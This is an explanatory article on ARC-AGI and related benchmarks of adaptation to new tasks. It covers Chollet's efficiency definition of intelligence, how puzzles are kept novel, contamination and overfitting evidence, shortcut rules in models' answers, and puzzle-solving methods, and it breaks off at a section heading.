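# Benchmarks of adaptation to new tasks in AI, and the reporting of computational cost with accuracy

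## What does it mean to test a system on new tasks?

An AI benchmark is a set of problems with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Most benchmarks measure how well a system does tasks it has had ample opportunity to practise, such as answering medical questions or fixing software. A smaller group measures whether a system can work out a task it has never seen, and how many resources it uses to do so. The best developed of these is ARC-AGI, short for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet published it in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, now maintains it and runs prize contests on it. The foundation's leaderboard shows each run's cost and score, a practice that stems from how Chollet defined intelligence.

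In a simple puzzle in the ARC-AGI style, the solver sees two worked examples. The first input is a black five-by-five grid with a red bar of three cells along the top row, a blue pair of cells lower down, and a single green cell in the bottom right corner. The output is a single row of three red cells. The second input is a six-by-six grid with a single red cell near the top, a blue pair at the left edge, and a yellow two-by-two block in the bottom right corner. The output is a two-by-two grid, all yellow.

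After the red example alone, several rules fit: keep the red shape, keep the top one, or keep the largest. The yellow example rules out the first two, leaving "cut out the largest shape and drop the rest". The test input is a seven-by-seven grid with a blue pair at the top right, a green bar five cells tall down the left edge, and a red two-by-two block at the lower right. The answer is a grid five cells tall and one wide, all green. A solver that had concluded from the red example that green shapes are small and can always be ignored would get it wrong.

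Real ARC-AGI puzzles have the same form. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks with two or more example pairs (the median is three), grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and two attempts at each test input. The design depends on every task having a different rule, so that working out "keep the largest shape" in one puzzle helps little with the next. A novel task, in this sense, is one whose rule neither the system nor, ideally, its developers have seen before the test.

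### Skill and the ability to learn

Each puzzle has a new rule because a high score on a familiar task does not necessarily show that a system is good at learning, as Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper published with the puzzles. Somebody may have supplied the skill, either by building knowledge of the task into the system or by giving it practically unlimited practice. ARC Prize says that unlimited built-in knowledge or training data lets developers "buy" levels of skill, which masks the system's own ability to generalise. A table that lists the correct reply to every exam question would get full marks without learning anything. Less extreme cases are harder to spot. For example, a program that beats every human champion at Go has not shown that it could quickly learn another board game.

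Chollet sorted systems by how much novelty they can absorb:

- **None.** A noughts-and-crosses program that stores the right move for every position never meets anything uncertain.
- **Local generalisation.** The system copes with new instances of a known task. An image classifier that has studied thousands of photographs of cats recognises a cat it has not seen.
- **Broad generalisation.** The system handles a wide family of related tasks, including situations its designers did not foresee. A household robot that could walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee would qualify.
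- **Extreme generalisation.** The system handles tasks that share only abstract features with anything in its past. People are the standard example.

In 2019 he placed machine learning at the local level, with research beginning to reach for the broad one.

Novelty also depends on whose experience one counts. A puzzle may be new to a program but familiar to the people who wrote it, in which case their foresight contributes to the result. Chollet therefore distinguished system-centric generalisation, where the situation must be new only to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, where it must also be new to the developers. The first public contest on his puzzles, in 2020, illustrates the difference. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of grid operations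 that people had written by hand. The hidden puzzles were new to the program, but the people who chose the operations knew what such puzzles look like, so they deserve part of the credit.

Every test must assume some knowledge, because a solver with no assumptions could not even see the green bar as one thing. Chollet therefore specified what his puzzles assume. They rely only on what developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke call core knowledge: objects that hold together and persist, simple geometry and topology (inside and outside, symmetry, connectedness), small-number arithmetic, and the idea that some things act with goals. Chollet and colleagues write that children typically have these notions before the age of four and that all humans share them. The worked puzzle above requires only two, seeing touching cells of one colour as an object and comparing sizes.

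The newest generation of the benchmark, described in *ARC-AGI-3*, excludes numerals, letters, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". A player who has never seen a traffic light should therefore not be at a disadvantage. If all players start with roughly the same small amount of knowledge, differences in their results are more likely to reflect differences in learning.

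### The definition as a ratio

Formal measures of machine intelligence existed before 2019. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a paper from 2006, took the reward an agent collects in every environment that a computer could simulate and added it all up, with simpler environments weighing more. Their measure rewards breadth. It has no penalty for an agent that owes its performance to what its makers put in, and this is where Chollet departed from it. ARC Prize quotes his definition: intelligence is "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", judged in the light of what the system knew at the outset, how much practice it had and how big a leap the tasks demand beyond that practice. Stripped to its skeleton, it is a ratio averaged over the tasks in question:

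**I = average of (S × G) / (P + E)**

S is the skill the system reaches on a task, weighted by how much the task matters. G is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the practice material does not reveal. P is the system's priors, the part of the solution it had before it started. E is experience, the relevant new information it received while learning. The full version of the formula also averages over courses of practice that could lead to the same skill.

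Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar board game and both end up winning 90% of their games against the same opponent, so S is 0.9 for each. Let G be 0.5, give both the same modest background (P = 1), and count every ten practice games as one unit of experience (E). Anna reaches 90% after 20 games, so her ratio is 0.45 / (1 + 2), or 0.15. Ben needs 80 games, so his is 0.45 / (1 + 8), or 0.05. They would score the same on a test of skill, but on Chollet's measure Anna is three times as intelligent over this very narrow scope. A program that reached the same skill with P = 8 and E = 1, because its author had written most of the strategy into it, would also score 0.05. The measure gives prior knowledge and practice equal weight.

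Measurements on current systems show the same separation. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested several frontier models (the most capable general models of the day) on board games over 20 rounds of practice. The models' weights stayed fixed, but between rounds each model could revise a store of notes, strategies and small programs that was passed to its next instance. The scores came from separate games that the model could not study. In the harder of two chess settings, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5% to 73.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from near zero to 36.9%, so the two gained about the same amount although Fable 5 started as the stronger player.

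Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level across chess, Go and the connection game Hex combined. But GPT-5.6 Sol gained at a rate of 298 percentage points per $1,000 of learning cost until its curve flattened, against 57 for Claude Fable 5. In the dungeon game NetHack, GPT-5.6 Sol's mean score fell with practice, from about 570 to about 420. Its efficiency in learning board games did not carry over to a different kind of game, which shows why the phrase "over a scope of tasks" matters in Chollet's definition. The dollar figures also depend on each provider's prices, which are unrelated to how well a model learns.

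Nobody can directly calculate Chollet's ratio for an AI system. He defined G, P and E using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and no general procedure can find that program. Even with a good approximation, measuring P would require an inventory of everything relevant in the system's memory at the start, which nobody could compile for a model trained on much of the internet. Somebody would also have to list the tasks in the scope and decide how much value to assign to each.

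Benchmarks of adaptation to new tasks are designed to limit how much a solver can rely on prior knowledge and experience. Their puzzles require only core knowledge and come with a handful of example pairs. Each puzzle also uses a new rule, which keeps generalisation difficult. If these limits hold, the percentage of puzzles solved is some evidence of the ability to learn. However, nothing in a puzzle prevents a developer from training a model beforehand on millions of similar ones. This would increase the model's prior knowledge and experience, but the score would reflect only its skill.

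### Data, actions and computation

Chollet's definition has experience in the denominator, so it measures efficiency and included a form of cost years before leaderboards reported dollar figures. But "cost" covers several resources, and a system can use less of one by using more of another.

A system can use training data, actions and computation to solve a new task. Chollet's 2019 formula counts only training data, which includes examples, games, text and anything else that carries information about the solution. Actions are moves in an environment. They also provide information, but a wrong move may lose a life or waste a turn that the player cannot get back. Computation is the processing that a system does on what it already has. Chollet left it out because he restricted the ratio to information, but he listed computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions.

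Two results from Chollet and colleagues illustrate that the amount of data a system uses and the amount of computation it uses are only loosely related. CompressARC, a tiny neural network with 76,000 adjustable numbers, starts from random values and sees no data except the single puzzle it is solving. It solves 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 test set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. It uses about as little data as a system can, but it is slow by human standards. On another ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (word fragments) of intermediate reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons at greater length, used 138,000. Both models saw the same examples, so Chollet's E was the same for both as far as the puzzle itself goes, and they differed only in computation.

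*ARC-AGI-3*, the report on the newest ARC-AGI benchmark, names data, time, computation and risk as resources and combines them into one measure, the number of actions a player needs to get through an environment on first contact. This measure allows a direct comparison between a person and a machine, and it penalises blind trial and error. However, it doesn't capture computation, because the report excludes reasoning steps and tool calls from the count. A model could deliberate for an hour over each move and still appear efficient. That leaves money as the stand-in for computation, which is one reason the leaderboard also has a cost axis. For the fixed puzzles, the usual figure is cost per task, the amount spent on one test puzzle. The winning entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.20 per task.

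### The case for plain performance

Many researchers would reject the denominator altogether. They would say that a system that gives correct answers in a field is intelligent in that field, however it acquired the ability. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a language model that reliably solves a certain kind of problem has its parameters frozen and its output made fully deterministic. The model can no longer learn, but by the paper's definition it is still intelligent within that domain. The paper treats the speed at which a system acquires skill as a separate dimension that is worth measuring in its own right.

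Chollet replies that this confuses intelligence with its product, skill. Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud restate the point in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), arguing that intelligence creates skills, which are specific solutions to specific problems, but that skills are not themselves intelligence. On this view, the frozen model's skills are the product of earlier learning, both in its training and by its engineers.

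Part of this disagreement is about what the word "intelligence" should mean. A hospital that wants scans read correctly has no reason to care how the reader learned. How a system learned does matter when someone wants to predict what it will do on a task that nobody prepared it for, because past performance is a poor guide unless one knows what it took to achieve. This is a good reason to measure skill acquisition separately, even for those who think intelligence involves more than acquiring skills.

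*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that learning efficiency is inexact and presupposes a constant rate of learning. This slightly overstates the problem with Chollet's formula, which fixes a level of skill and adds up everything needed to reach it, however uneven the progress. But the ranking of two learners can depend on the level chosen. If Anna learns fast and then stalls while Ben improves steadily, Anna is more efficient at a low threshold and Ben at a high one. Singh and colleagues faced a similar problem. Their measure falls as spending continues after a model has stopped improving, so they had to choose a stopping point, and settled on 90% of the fitted gain.

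The most important objection to a benchmark is that its puzzles may not measure the ability its definition describes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions of artificial general intelligence, finds that Chollet's definition can be tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the test measures aptitude for that class, while definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems trivially pass. It also notes that the people who wrote the benchmark keep substantial control over its design and revision. Careful wording of the definition cannot resolve the objection. Researchers have to test whether systems that do well on the puzzles also adapt well to other tasks.

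### Three generations of ARC-AGI

Chollet and his colleagues have revised the test twice as AI systems improved. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the rules more complex. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people take about 30 seconds on average over an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds over an ARC-AGI-2 task. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the worked examples with games, which ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". In every generation, the organisers publish some tasks and withhold others. They use a semi-private set to test commercial models through their providers' interfaces and a fully private set for the contest.

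| Generation | Released | Format | Hidden from the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Fixed grid puzzles with a few example pairs | The rule that turns input into output |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same grid format, with harder puzzles | The rule, which now takes several steps of reasoning |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Turn-based games with several levels, on a 64 by 64 grid | The rules of the game and the goal |

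## How do designers keep test puzzles new, and where has this failed?

Once people publish a puzzle, discuss it or send it to a model, somebody can practise on it, so a benchmark of new tasks needs protection against practice. The organisers of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 give every puzzle its own rule and only a few examples, hide some of the puzzles, and limit how many answers a solver may give. For ARC-AGI-2, they also removed puzzles that exhaustive search can solve and tested the rest on members of the public. These measures make it hard to memorise answers, but they protect much less against a developer who generates similar puzzles in bulk and trains a model on them.

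### One rule per puzzle, and few examples

If two puzzles share a rule, practicing on one prepares a solver for the other. To prevent this, reviewers for *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) compared the candidate puzzles visually and treated two as duplicates if a single program would probably solve both. For example, a puzzle in which objects fall to the bottom of the grid and another in which they slide to the right would probably count as duplicates, because one program with a setting for the direction could solve both. ARC-AGI-1 was less strict, and some of its puzzles were so simple that similar patterns appeared elsewhere.

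Giving only a few examples of each puzzle also prevents machine-learning systems from improving the way they usually do, by seeing many instances of a task. To measure how much this matters, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built 1,600 new puzzles and trained a small vision network on them from scratch. With three examples of each puzzle, the network answered 17.6% of the test inputs correctly. With 24 examples, it answered 77.4%, more than any of the study's eight reasoning models (language models that produce a long chain of intermediate thinking before they answer) did with three. Many of these puzzles are therefore difficult mainly because there are so few examples.

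### Hidden puzzles and limited guesses

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Who can see the puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Everyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 100 (added in mid-2024) | 120 | The organisers, and companies whose models they test |
| Private | 100 | 120 | The organisers |

The ARC-AGI-2 training count comes from the research group Epoch AI. The 2025 contest report by Chollet and colleagues lists only 400 training puzzles, all from ARC-AGI-1.

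When the organisers send the semi-private puzzles to a commercial provider's servers, they have to trust the provider not to keep copies. Contest entries run in a sealed environment with no internet connection, so they can't send the puzzles to anyone. Each entry gets four graphics cards and 12 hours for 240 puzzles.

An answer counts only if every cell is right. Even a three-by-three grid in ten colours can be filled in a billion ways, so random guessing is almost certain to fail. Solvers get two attempts, and the second mainly helps when the examples fit more than one sensible rule.

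Scores can still reveal information about hidden puzzles. Suppose a team adds a routine to its program only for mirror symmetry, and its score on 100 hidden puzzles rises from 30 to 33. The team now knows that about three of the puzzles involve symmetry. The organisers used the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in four competitions between 2020 and 2024 and released an estimated 10,000 scores. Chollet and colleagues consider this a substantial risk, though they do not show that any particular result benefited. During the ARC-AGI-2 contest, the leaderboard shows only scores on the semi-private puzzles. The organisers withhold scores on the private puzzles until the contest has closed and the entrants have published their code.

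### Puzzles that search can solve

A new, hidden puzzle can still be a poor test if a computer can find its rule by trying every combination of simple operations. For example, a library of 100 grid operations, such as "rotate" or "keep the largest object", yields a million three-step programs. A computer can quickly run them all on the examples and keep those that reproduce the outputs. There are a trillion six-step programs, so this search works best on puzzles with short rules. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning.

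A search program won the 2020 contest with a score of 20%. When Chollet and colleagues pooled all the entries, they found that together the teams had solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly with variants of the same method. They concluded that nearly half of the set might be solvable by brute force. This is probably an overestimate, because the pooled total includes any puzzle that even one of the more than 900 teams solved by luck.

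For ARC-AGI-2, the designers wrote rules that are harder to find by search. In some puzzles, several rules interact. One example requires the solver to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In other puzzles, each step depends on the one before, so the solver must place the first four objects to know where the fifth goes. Sometimes a cue changes how the rule applies, as when the colour of a shape's outline determines whether shapes stack on the left or the right. Some puzzles also define their own symbols. In one, a key of small rectangles with holes shows which colour to give each shape, based on its number of holes.

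The 2020 winner's program scored 17% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on those of ARC-AGI-2. But the score of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that does not search a library of operations, also fell, from 53% to 3%. The new puzzles are harder in general, partly because they have larger grids and more objects.

### Trying the puzzles on people

At first, little evidence supported the claim that ARC puzzles are easy for people. Two people attempted the private ARC-AGI-1 set, scoring 97% and 98% and together solving every puzzle. In a later, much larger study, crowd workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation set, which is somewhat easier. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares that figure with the machine scores.

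Between November 2024 and May 2025, Chollet and colleagues had 407 people from varied occupations try candidate puzzles for ARC-AGI-2 in a conference room. They paid each person $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. Participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. Performance was not clearly related to occupation or to experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles, which supports the claim that the puzzles need no special knowledge.

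A puzzle remained a candidate if at least two people solved it, or one of its test inputs, within two attempts. The organisers therefore say that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2. This does not mean that any one person would get full marks. On the selected puzzles, people solved 66% of the test inputs they tried. The threshold is also easy to pass by chance. If only one person in five can solve a puzzle and ten people try it, there is a 62% probability that at least two succeed. On the other hand, the pay may have lowered the results, since people who earned $5 per solution in a fixed time had a reason to skip hard puzzles.

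The sources disagree about how long people need to solve a second-generation puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* gives an average of 2.7 minutes, while *ARC-AGI-3* gives 5 minutes. Depending on the figure, second-generation puzzles take people between five and ten times as long as first-generation ones.

The designers also used the human results to balance the difficulty of the evaluation sets. In ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation puzzles were easier than the private ones, which made scores hard to compare. In ARC-AGI-2, average human accuracy on the three evaluation sets differs by no more than one percentage point. ARC Prize expects the scores of a system that has not overfitted to agree just as closely, so a system that does far better on the public puzzles has probably practised on them. But if the hidden puzzles are statistically like the public ones, practising on anything that resembles the public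 puzzles also prepares a system for the hidden ones.

### Puzzles from a generator

Writing and testing puzzles by hand is slow, and a puzzle is no longer new once it becomes public. Designers can instead use a generator, a program that produces puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues' generator combines three parts: a layout (say, a hollow yellow rectangle with red markers around and inside it), a selector (the markers inside the rectangle) and an action (turn them green). Changing the selector to "everything above the rectangle" gives a different puzzle. Because each puzzle is a program, the generator can also supply any number of examples with correct answers. People still have to check the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues reviewed the output by hand, found inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples in 6.2% of the puzzles, and corrected them.

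Some generators, such as those in RE-ARC and ARC-GEN, produce only new instances of old rules. Each collection has one generator for each of the 400 public training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. They are useful for testing whether a solver has grasped a rule, but even this can go wrong. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a puzzle on a three-by-three grid in which each row has one grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the whole row. ARC-GEN keeps to this format, but RE-ARC also makes wider grids, divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to which region contains the odd cell. That rule fits the original examples, but they give no reason to infer it. Beger and colleagues asked models to write programs for such puzzles, and only about 3% of the programs passed when checked on RE-ARC's wider range of instances.

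A more basic limit of a generator that invents rules is that it builds all its puzzles from the same set of parts. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) compares about 96,000 synthetic puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-2 with the real ones. When the output is smaller than the input, it is a crop of the input in 23.7% of cases in the real training set but only 0.1% in the synthetic corpus, whose filters reject puzzles that cropping solves. The output keeps one fixed size across all examples in 41.3% of real training puzzles but only 0.2% of synthetic ones. The generator has no rules in which a colour has its own meaning or the output is larger than the input, so training a solver on more of its puzzles would not expose it to these cases.

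Puzzle writers have habits too, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* finds statistical regularities in the rules of ARC-AGI-1. But unlike a generator, which can only recombine what its author put in, a person can have an idea that no earlier puzzle contains. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) points out that scores on the offshoots of ARC are not directly comparable, because rotating old puzzles, synthesising new ones and drawing fresh instances each change the mix of tasks differently.

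### Practice on lookalike puzzles

Synthetic puzzles are excellent training material, though they may be a weak test of novelty. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which a developer asks a model to write more puzzles of the same type and then solve them. A program can easily check the solutions because an ARC answer is either exactly right or wrong. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeats the cycle with the improved model. This process can generate millions of puzzles.

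Practice puzzles can make a hidden puzzle largely familiar even if none of them matches it. Suppose a rule consists of a layout, a selector and an action, and a model has practised on 30 of each in thousands of combinations. A hidden puzzle that combines the same parts in a new way then requires little that the model has not done before. Keeping the test puzzles hidden still prevents the model from memorising their answers.

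Some developers openly train their models on ARC-style puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) describes the winning entry in the 2025 contest as a "synthetic-data-driven ensemble", and the corpus of 96,000 puzzles exists to train open models. No rule forbids this, and the organisers publish the training set partly so that people can train on it. It is harder to establish what commercial models were trained on, because the companies disclose little about their data. *PotARCin* mentions reports that o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that frontier models have overfitted to both generations of the benchmark, though it cannot tell whether this was accidental or deliberate.

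Its published evidence is a line of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test presents each grid as rows of digits from 0 to 9, which people see as colours on a screen. The prompt did not include the benchmark's name or the colour code, but Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches the code for both digits. A model that knew the ten colours but not which digit each stood for would guess both correctly once in 90 tries.

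This is strong evidence that Deep Think was trained on ARC material and recognised the format. It is not evidence that any hidden puzzle leaked, because the colour code and 800 puzzles have been public since 2019, and copies of these on the web would be enough to explain what the model wrote. The line also doesn't show whether Google trained the model on millions of similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much the familiarity raised the score.

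In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues gave the public evaluation puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after replacing the ten digits that encode the puzzles with symbols such as "!", "?" and "&", leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. On ARC-AGI-1, the model's accuracy fell from 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs with digits to 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. They conclude that the model has overfitted to the digits.

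Part of the drop may have another cause. Grids of digits are common in programming and mathematics, so a model may handle any grid of punctuation marks less reliably, even if it has never seen an ARC puzzle. A control task unrelated to ARC, run in both notations, would help separate the two explanations. GPT-5.2 still kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of its success on these puzzles did not depend on the familiar digits. The puzzles were public, however, and may have been familiar in other ways.

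*ARC-AGI-3* proposes no longer matching the public and private sets statistically, so that private tasks would differ in kind from anything the organisers publish. Lookalikes of the public tasks would then be less useful, but a gap between public and private scores would no longer be a clear sign of overfitting.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver may find the right grid for the wrong reason, even on a puzzle it has never seen. Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell designed *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) with this in mind. It covers 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten puzzles per concept and three test inputs per puzzle, for a total of 480 items. A solver that understands a concept should be able to handle all its variations. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports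 that, in the original results, people got 91% right, the program that had won the first ARC contest got 52%, and GPT-4 got 25%.

By 2025 reasoning models had caught up, and Beger and colleagues studied how in a paper first circulated as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* They gave the 480 items to three models, each of which had to produce the output grid and state the rule in words. They then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that were wrong, and compared them with the rules people had written in the 2023 study. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt with reasoning effort, which controls how long a model thinks, set to medium. The last column shows results when the models could also write and run Python code.

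| Solver | Grids as text | Grids as images | Images, with Python | Correct text answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% | about 19% |
| People | not tested | 73% | not tested | about 7% |

In one puzzle the input is a single line of coloured cells, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the rarest colour codes, sorted them in ascending order and returned the second smallest. Its rule fits every example and gave the right answer, but it treats the codes as quantities when they are arbitrary labels. Renumbering the colours would therefore break this rule without affecting the one that takes the middle colour.

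These figures depend on human judgement about what a rule means. Four annotators independently classified 192 of the rules, and any two of them agreed about 85% of the time on average. About 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these were unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would rise to about 26% and nearly match o3's. Nobody has tested whether people who saw digits instead of colours would take the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues reply that this misses their point, which is that others had cited high scores on the text version as proof of humanlike abstraction, and the scores alone do not support that.

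Two studies from 2026 test understanding without requiring anyone to interpret a written rule. Mondorf and colleagues gave models ten test inputs for each of their new puzzles instead of the usual one to three. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the openly available models they tested, got 63.5% of the inputs right. It solved at least one input in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If it had always got either all ten inputs right or none, it would have solved all ten in about 63% of the puzzles. If its errors had been independent and equally likely on every input, the figure would have been about 1%. The actual figure is between these two, which suggests that the model often had a rule that was partly right, or applied a correct rule unreliably. A benchmark with one test input per puzzle would give full credit for many of the puzzles it only partly solved.

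*PotARCin* keeps each puzzle's rule but changes the task. The model writes a program for the rule, judges whether five new input-output pairs obey it, invents a valid pair, repairs a broken one, and finds a possible input for a given output. On the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, three proprietary models produced the correct output grid in 84–89% of cases. But the five models in the study each passed all five exercises on only 21–58% of those puzzles, and on 1–8% of 50 new handmade puzzles.

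Some of this drop is arithmetic, because a solver that passes each of five independent exercises 85% of the time passes all five only 44% of the time. The models did better than this calculation predicts. When a model had written a correct program for the rule and then failed another exercise, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only about a fifth of the time, so the mistake was usually not in the rule it had written down. However, each exercise ran in a fresh session, so the model could not consult its earlier program. The models also vary from run to run. GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. Without a formal human study, it is unclear how many people would pass all five exercises. The new puzzles may be harder as well as newer, since Beger and colleagues place them between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty.

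Evidence from the models' internal activity is more favourable to them. Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activity after it had read the examples of each puzzle. They then checked whether activity was more similar for two puzzles that need the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, than for two that don't. In the middle layers, it was more similar 73.4% of the time, against 50% by chance, and 71.6% of the time when the compared puzzles looked alike. The model therefore seems to represent an operation similarly across different puzzles. Because the researchers observed the activity without altering it, they could not establish whether the model uses these representations to find its answers.

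### Perception or reasoning

A different problem with image inputs is that scores can understate a model's reasoning. Models that solve most ConceptARC items as text fail nearly all of them as images, although the rules they state are often better than the grids they produce. With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of items but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 23.5% and 5.8%. When the rule was right but the grid was wrong, the model had understood the puzzle but made a mistake in reading or drawing the grid.

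Researchers had raised this objection to the text version much earlier. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* found that GPT-4 solved only 13 of 50 very simple ARC puzzles, and attributed many of the failures to difficulty recognising objects in a sequence of text. For example, the cells of a vertical bar, which people see as one object, are a whole row apart in the text.

In December 2024, days after OpenAI announced o3, anokas made the case in more detail in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*. Language models did well on small ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and badly on large ones, while size hardly affected people's success. Models before o3 struggled once the example grids had more than about 512 cells in total, and most puzzles cluster around 1,024. A model that learns to handle somewhat larger grids could therefore go from failing most puzzles to solving most of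 them, with little change in its reasoning. To test this, anokas took 39 puzzles that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved and doubled every row and column. The rules and the pictures would seem unchanged to a person, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged puzzles.

The experiment shows convincingly that grid size limited o1-mini's performance. But it tested one small model, now two years old, and anokas estimated that o3 could handle about eight times as many cells as its predecessors. Grid size therefore probably explains more of the sudden rise in ARC-AGI-1 scores in late 2024 than of current models' performance, although the larger grids in ARC-AGI-2 may have restored some of the effect.

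Defenders of the benchmark can answer that a general intelligence ought to cope with an awkward format. anokas grants that this is reasonable, but repeats the comparison that a grid puzzle in text is to a language model what a four-dimensional puzzle would be to a person. Another answer is to build solvers that suit the puzzles. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2026) treats each puzzle as the translation of one image into another and places the grids on a canvas that a vision network can process like a photograph. Mondorf and colleagues trained a network of this design with only three examples per puzzle, and it did far worse than the best language models reading text. A suitable way of representing the grid was therefore not enough, though the network was also tiny and had no earlier training.

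Poor perception also cannot easily explain the pattern of errors in reasoning models. On Mondorf and colleagues' puzzles, Qwen3.5-27B got 83% of the test inputs right for the concept "center" and 73% for "above and below", but only 40% when it had to put objects in order, 36% when it had to tell same from different, and 33% when it had to count. All of these puzzles were text grids in the same format, so a model that could not read them would have failed on "center" too. The concepts it did poorly on require comparing several objects or keeping a tally. However, they also require more accurate reading, and the study did not separate the two.

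## How do AI systems solve puzzles they have not seen?

AI systems have solved hidden ARC puzzles in four main ways. The winner of the 2020 contest searched through chains of hand-written grid operations. Later contest teams trained a neural network on the examples in each test puzzle before it answered. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering. In refinement loops, a language model proposes a rule, checks it against the examples and revises it.

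The puzzle whose rule is "cut out the largest shape and drop the rest" can illustrate all of these methods. In its two examples, the shapes kept are a red bar and a yellow block. The answer for the test input is a green bar, which is larger than the red block beside it.

### Searching through hand-written operations

Johan Sokrates Wind, who competed as "icecuber", won the 2020 contest with a program that treats a rule as a chain of simple grid operations. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) describes how it works. Wind wrote 42 functions that each turn one grid into another, for example by cropping it or filling in the inside of an object. Some functions come in several versions (the one that erases a colour has ten), which makes 142 versions in all. The program applies every version to the input grids, then every version to each result, and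 repeats this for up to four steps, which allows about 400 million chains.

If the library has suitable functions, the program can solve the largest-shape puzzle in two steps. It erases everything but the largest object, then crops the grid to what is left. The program would also try keeping only the topmost object before cropping. This reproduces the red bar in the first example, but it fails on the second because it returns a single red cell instead of the yellow block.

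Some outputs combine several parts, such as a recoloured shape and a frame around it, which no single chain produces. Wind's program therefore keeps up to ten million of the grids that its chains generate and lays some of them over one another like transparent sheets. At each step it adds the grid that best matches the cells not yet accounted for. The program solved 20.6% of the private puzzles with this method.

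*MADIL* (2025), which presents a rival method, puts the practical limit of brute-force search at three or four steps. MADIL favors candidate rules that describe the examples briefly, and it finds solutions with up to 46 elements. Only four puzzles had a correct solution with four elements or fewer. Even so, MADIL solved 59 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, while Wind's program solved 117. One of Wind's functions can probably do what takes many MADIL elements, so what the programmer builds into each step seems to matter more than the number of steps.

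The library also never grows, so if a puzzle needs an operation that Wind did not write, the program can solve it only when some combination of the existing operations has the same effect. The runner-up in 2020, which used a genetic algorithm to combine 50 hand-written operations, had the same limitation. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* quotes Wind as writing, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI".

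### Training on the puzzle itself

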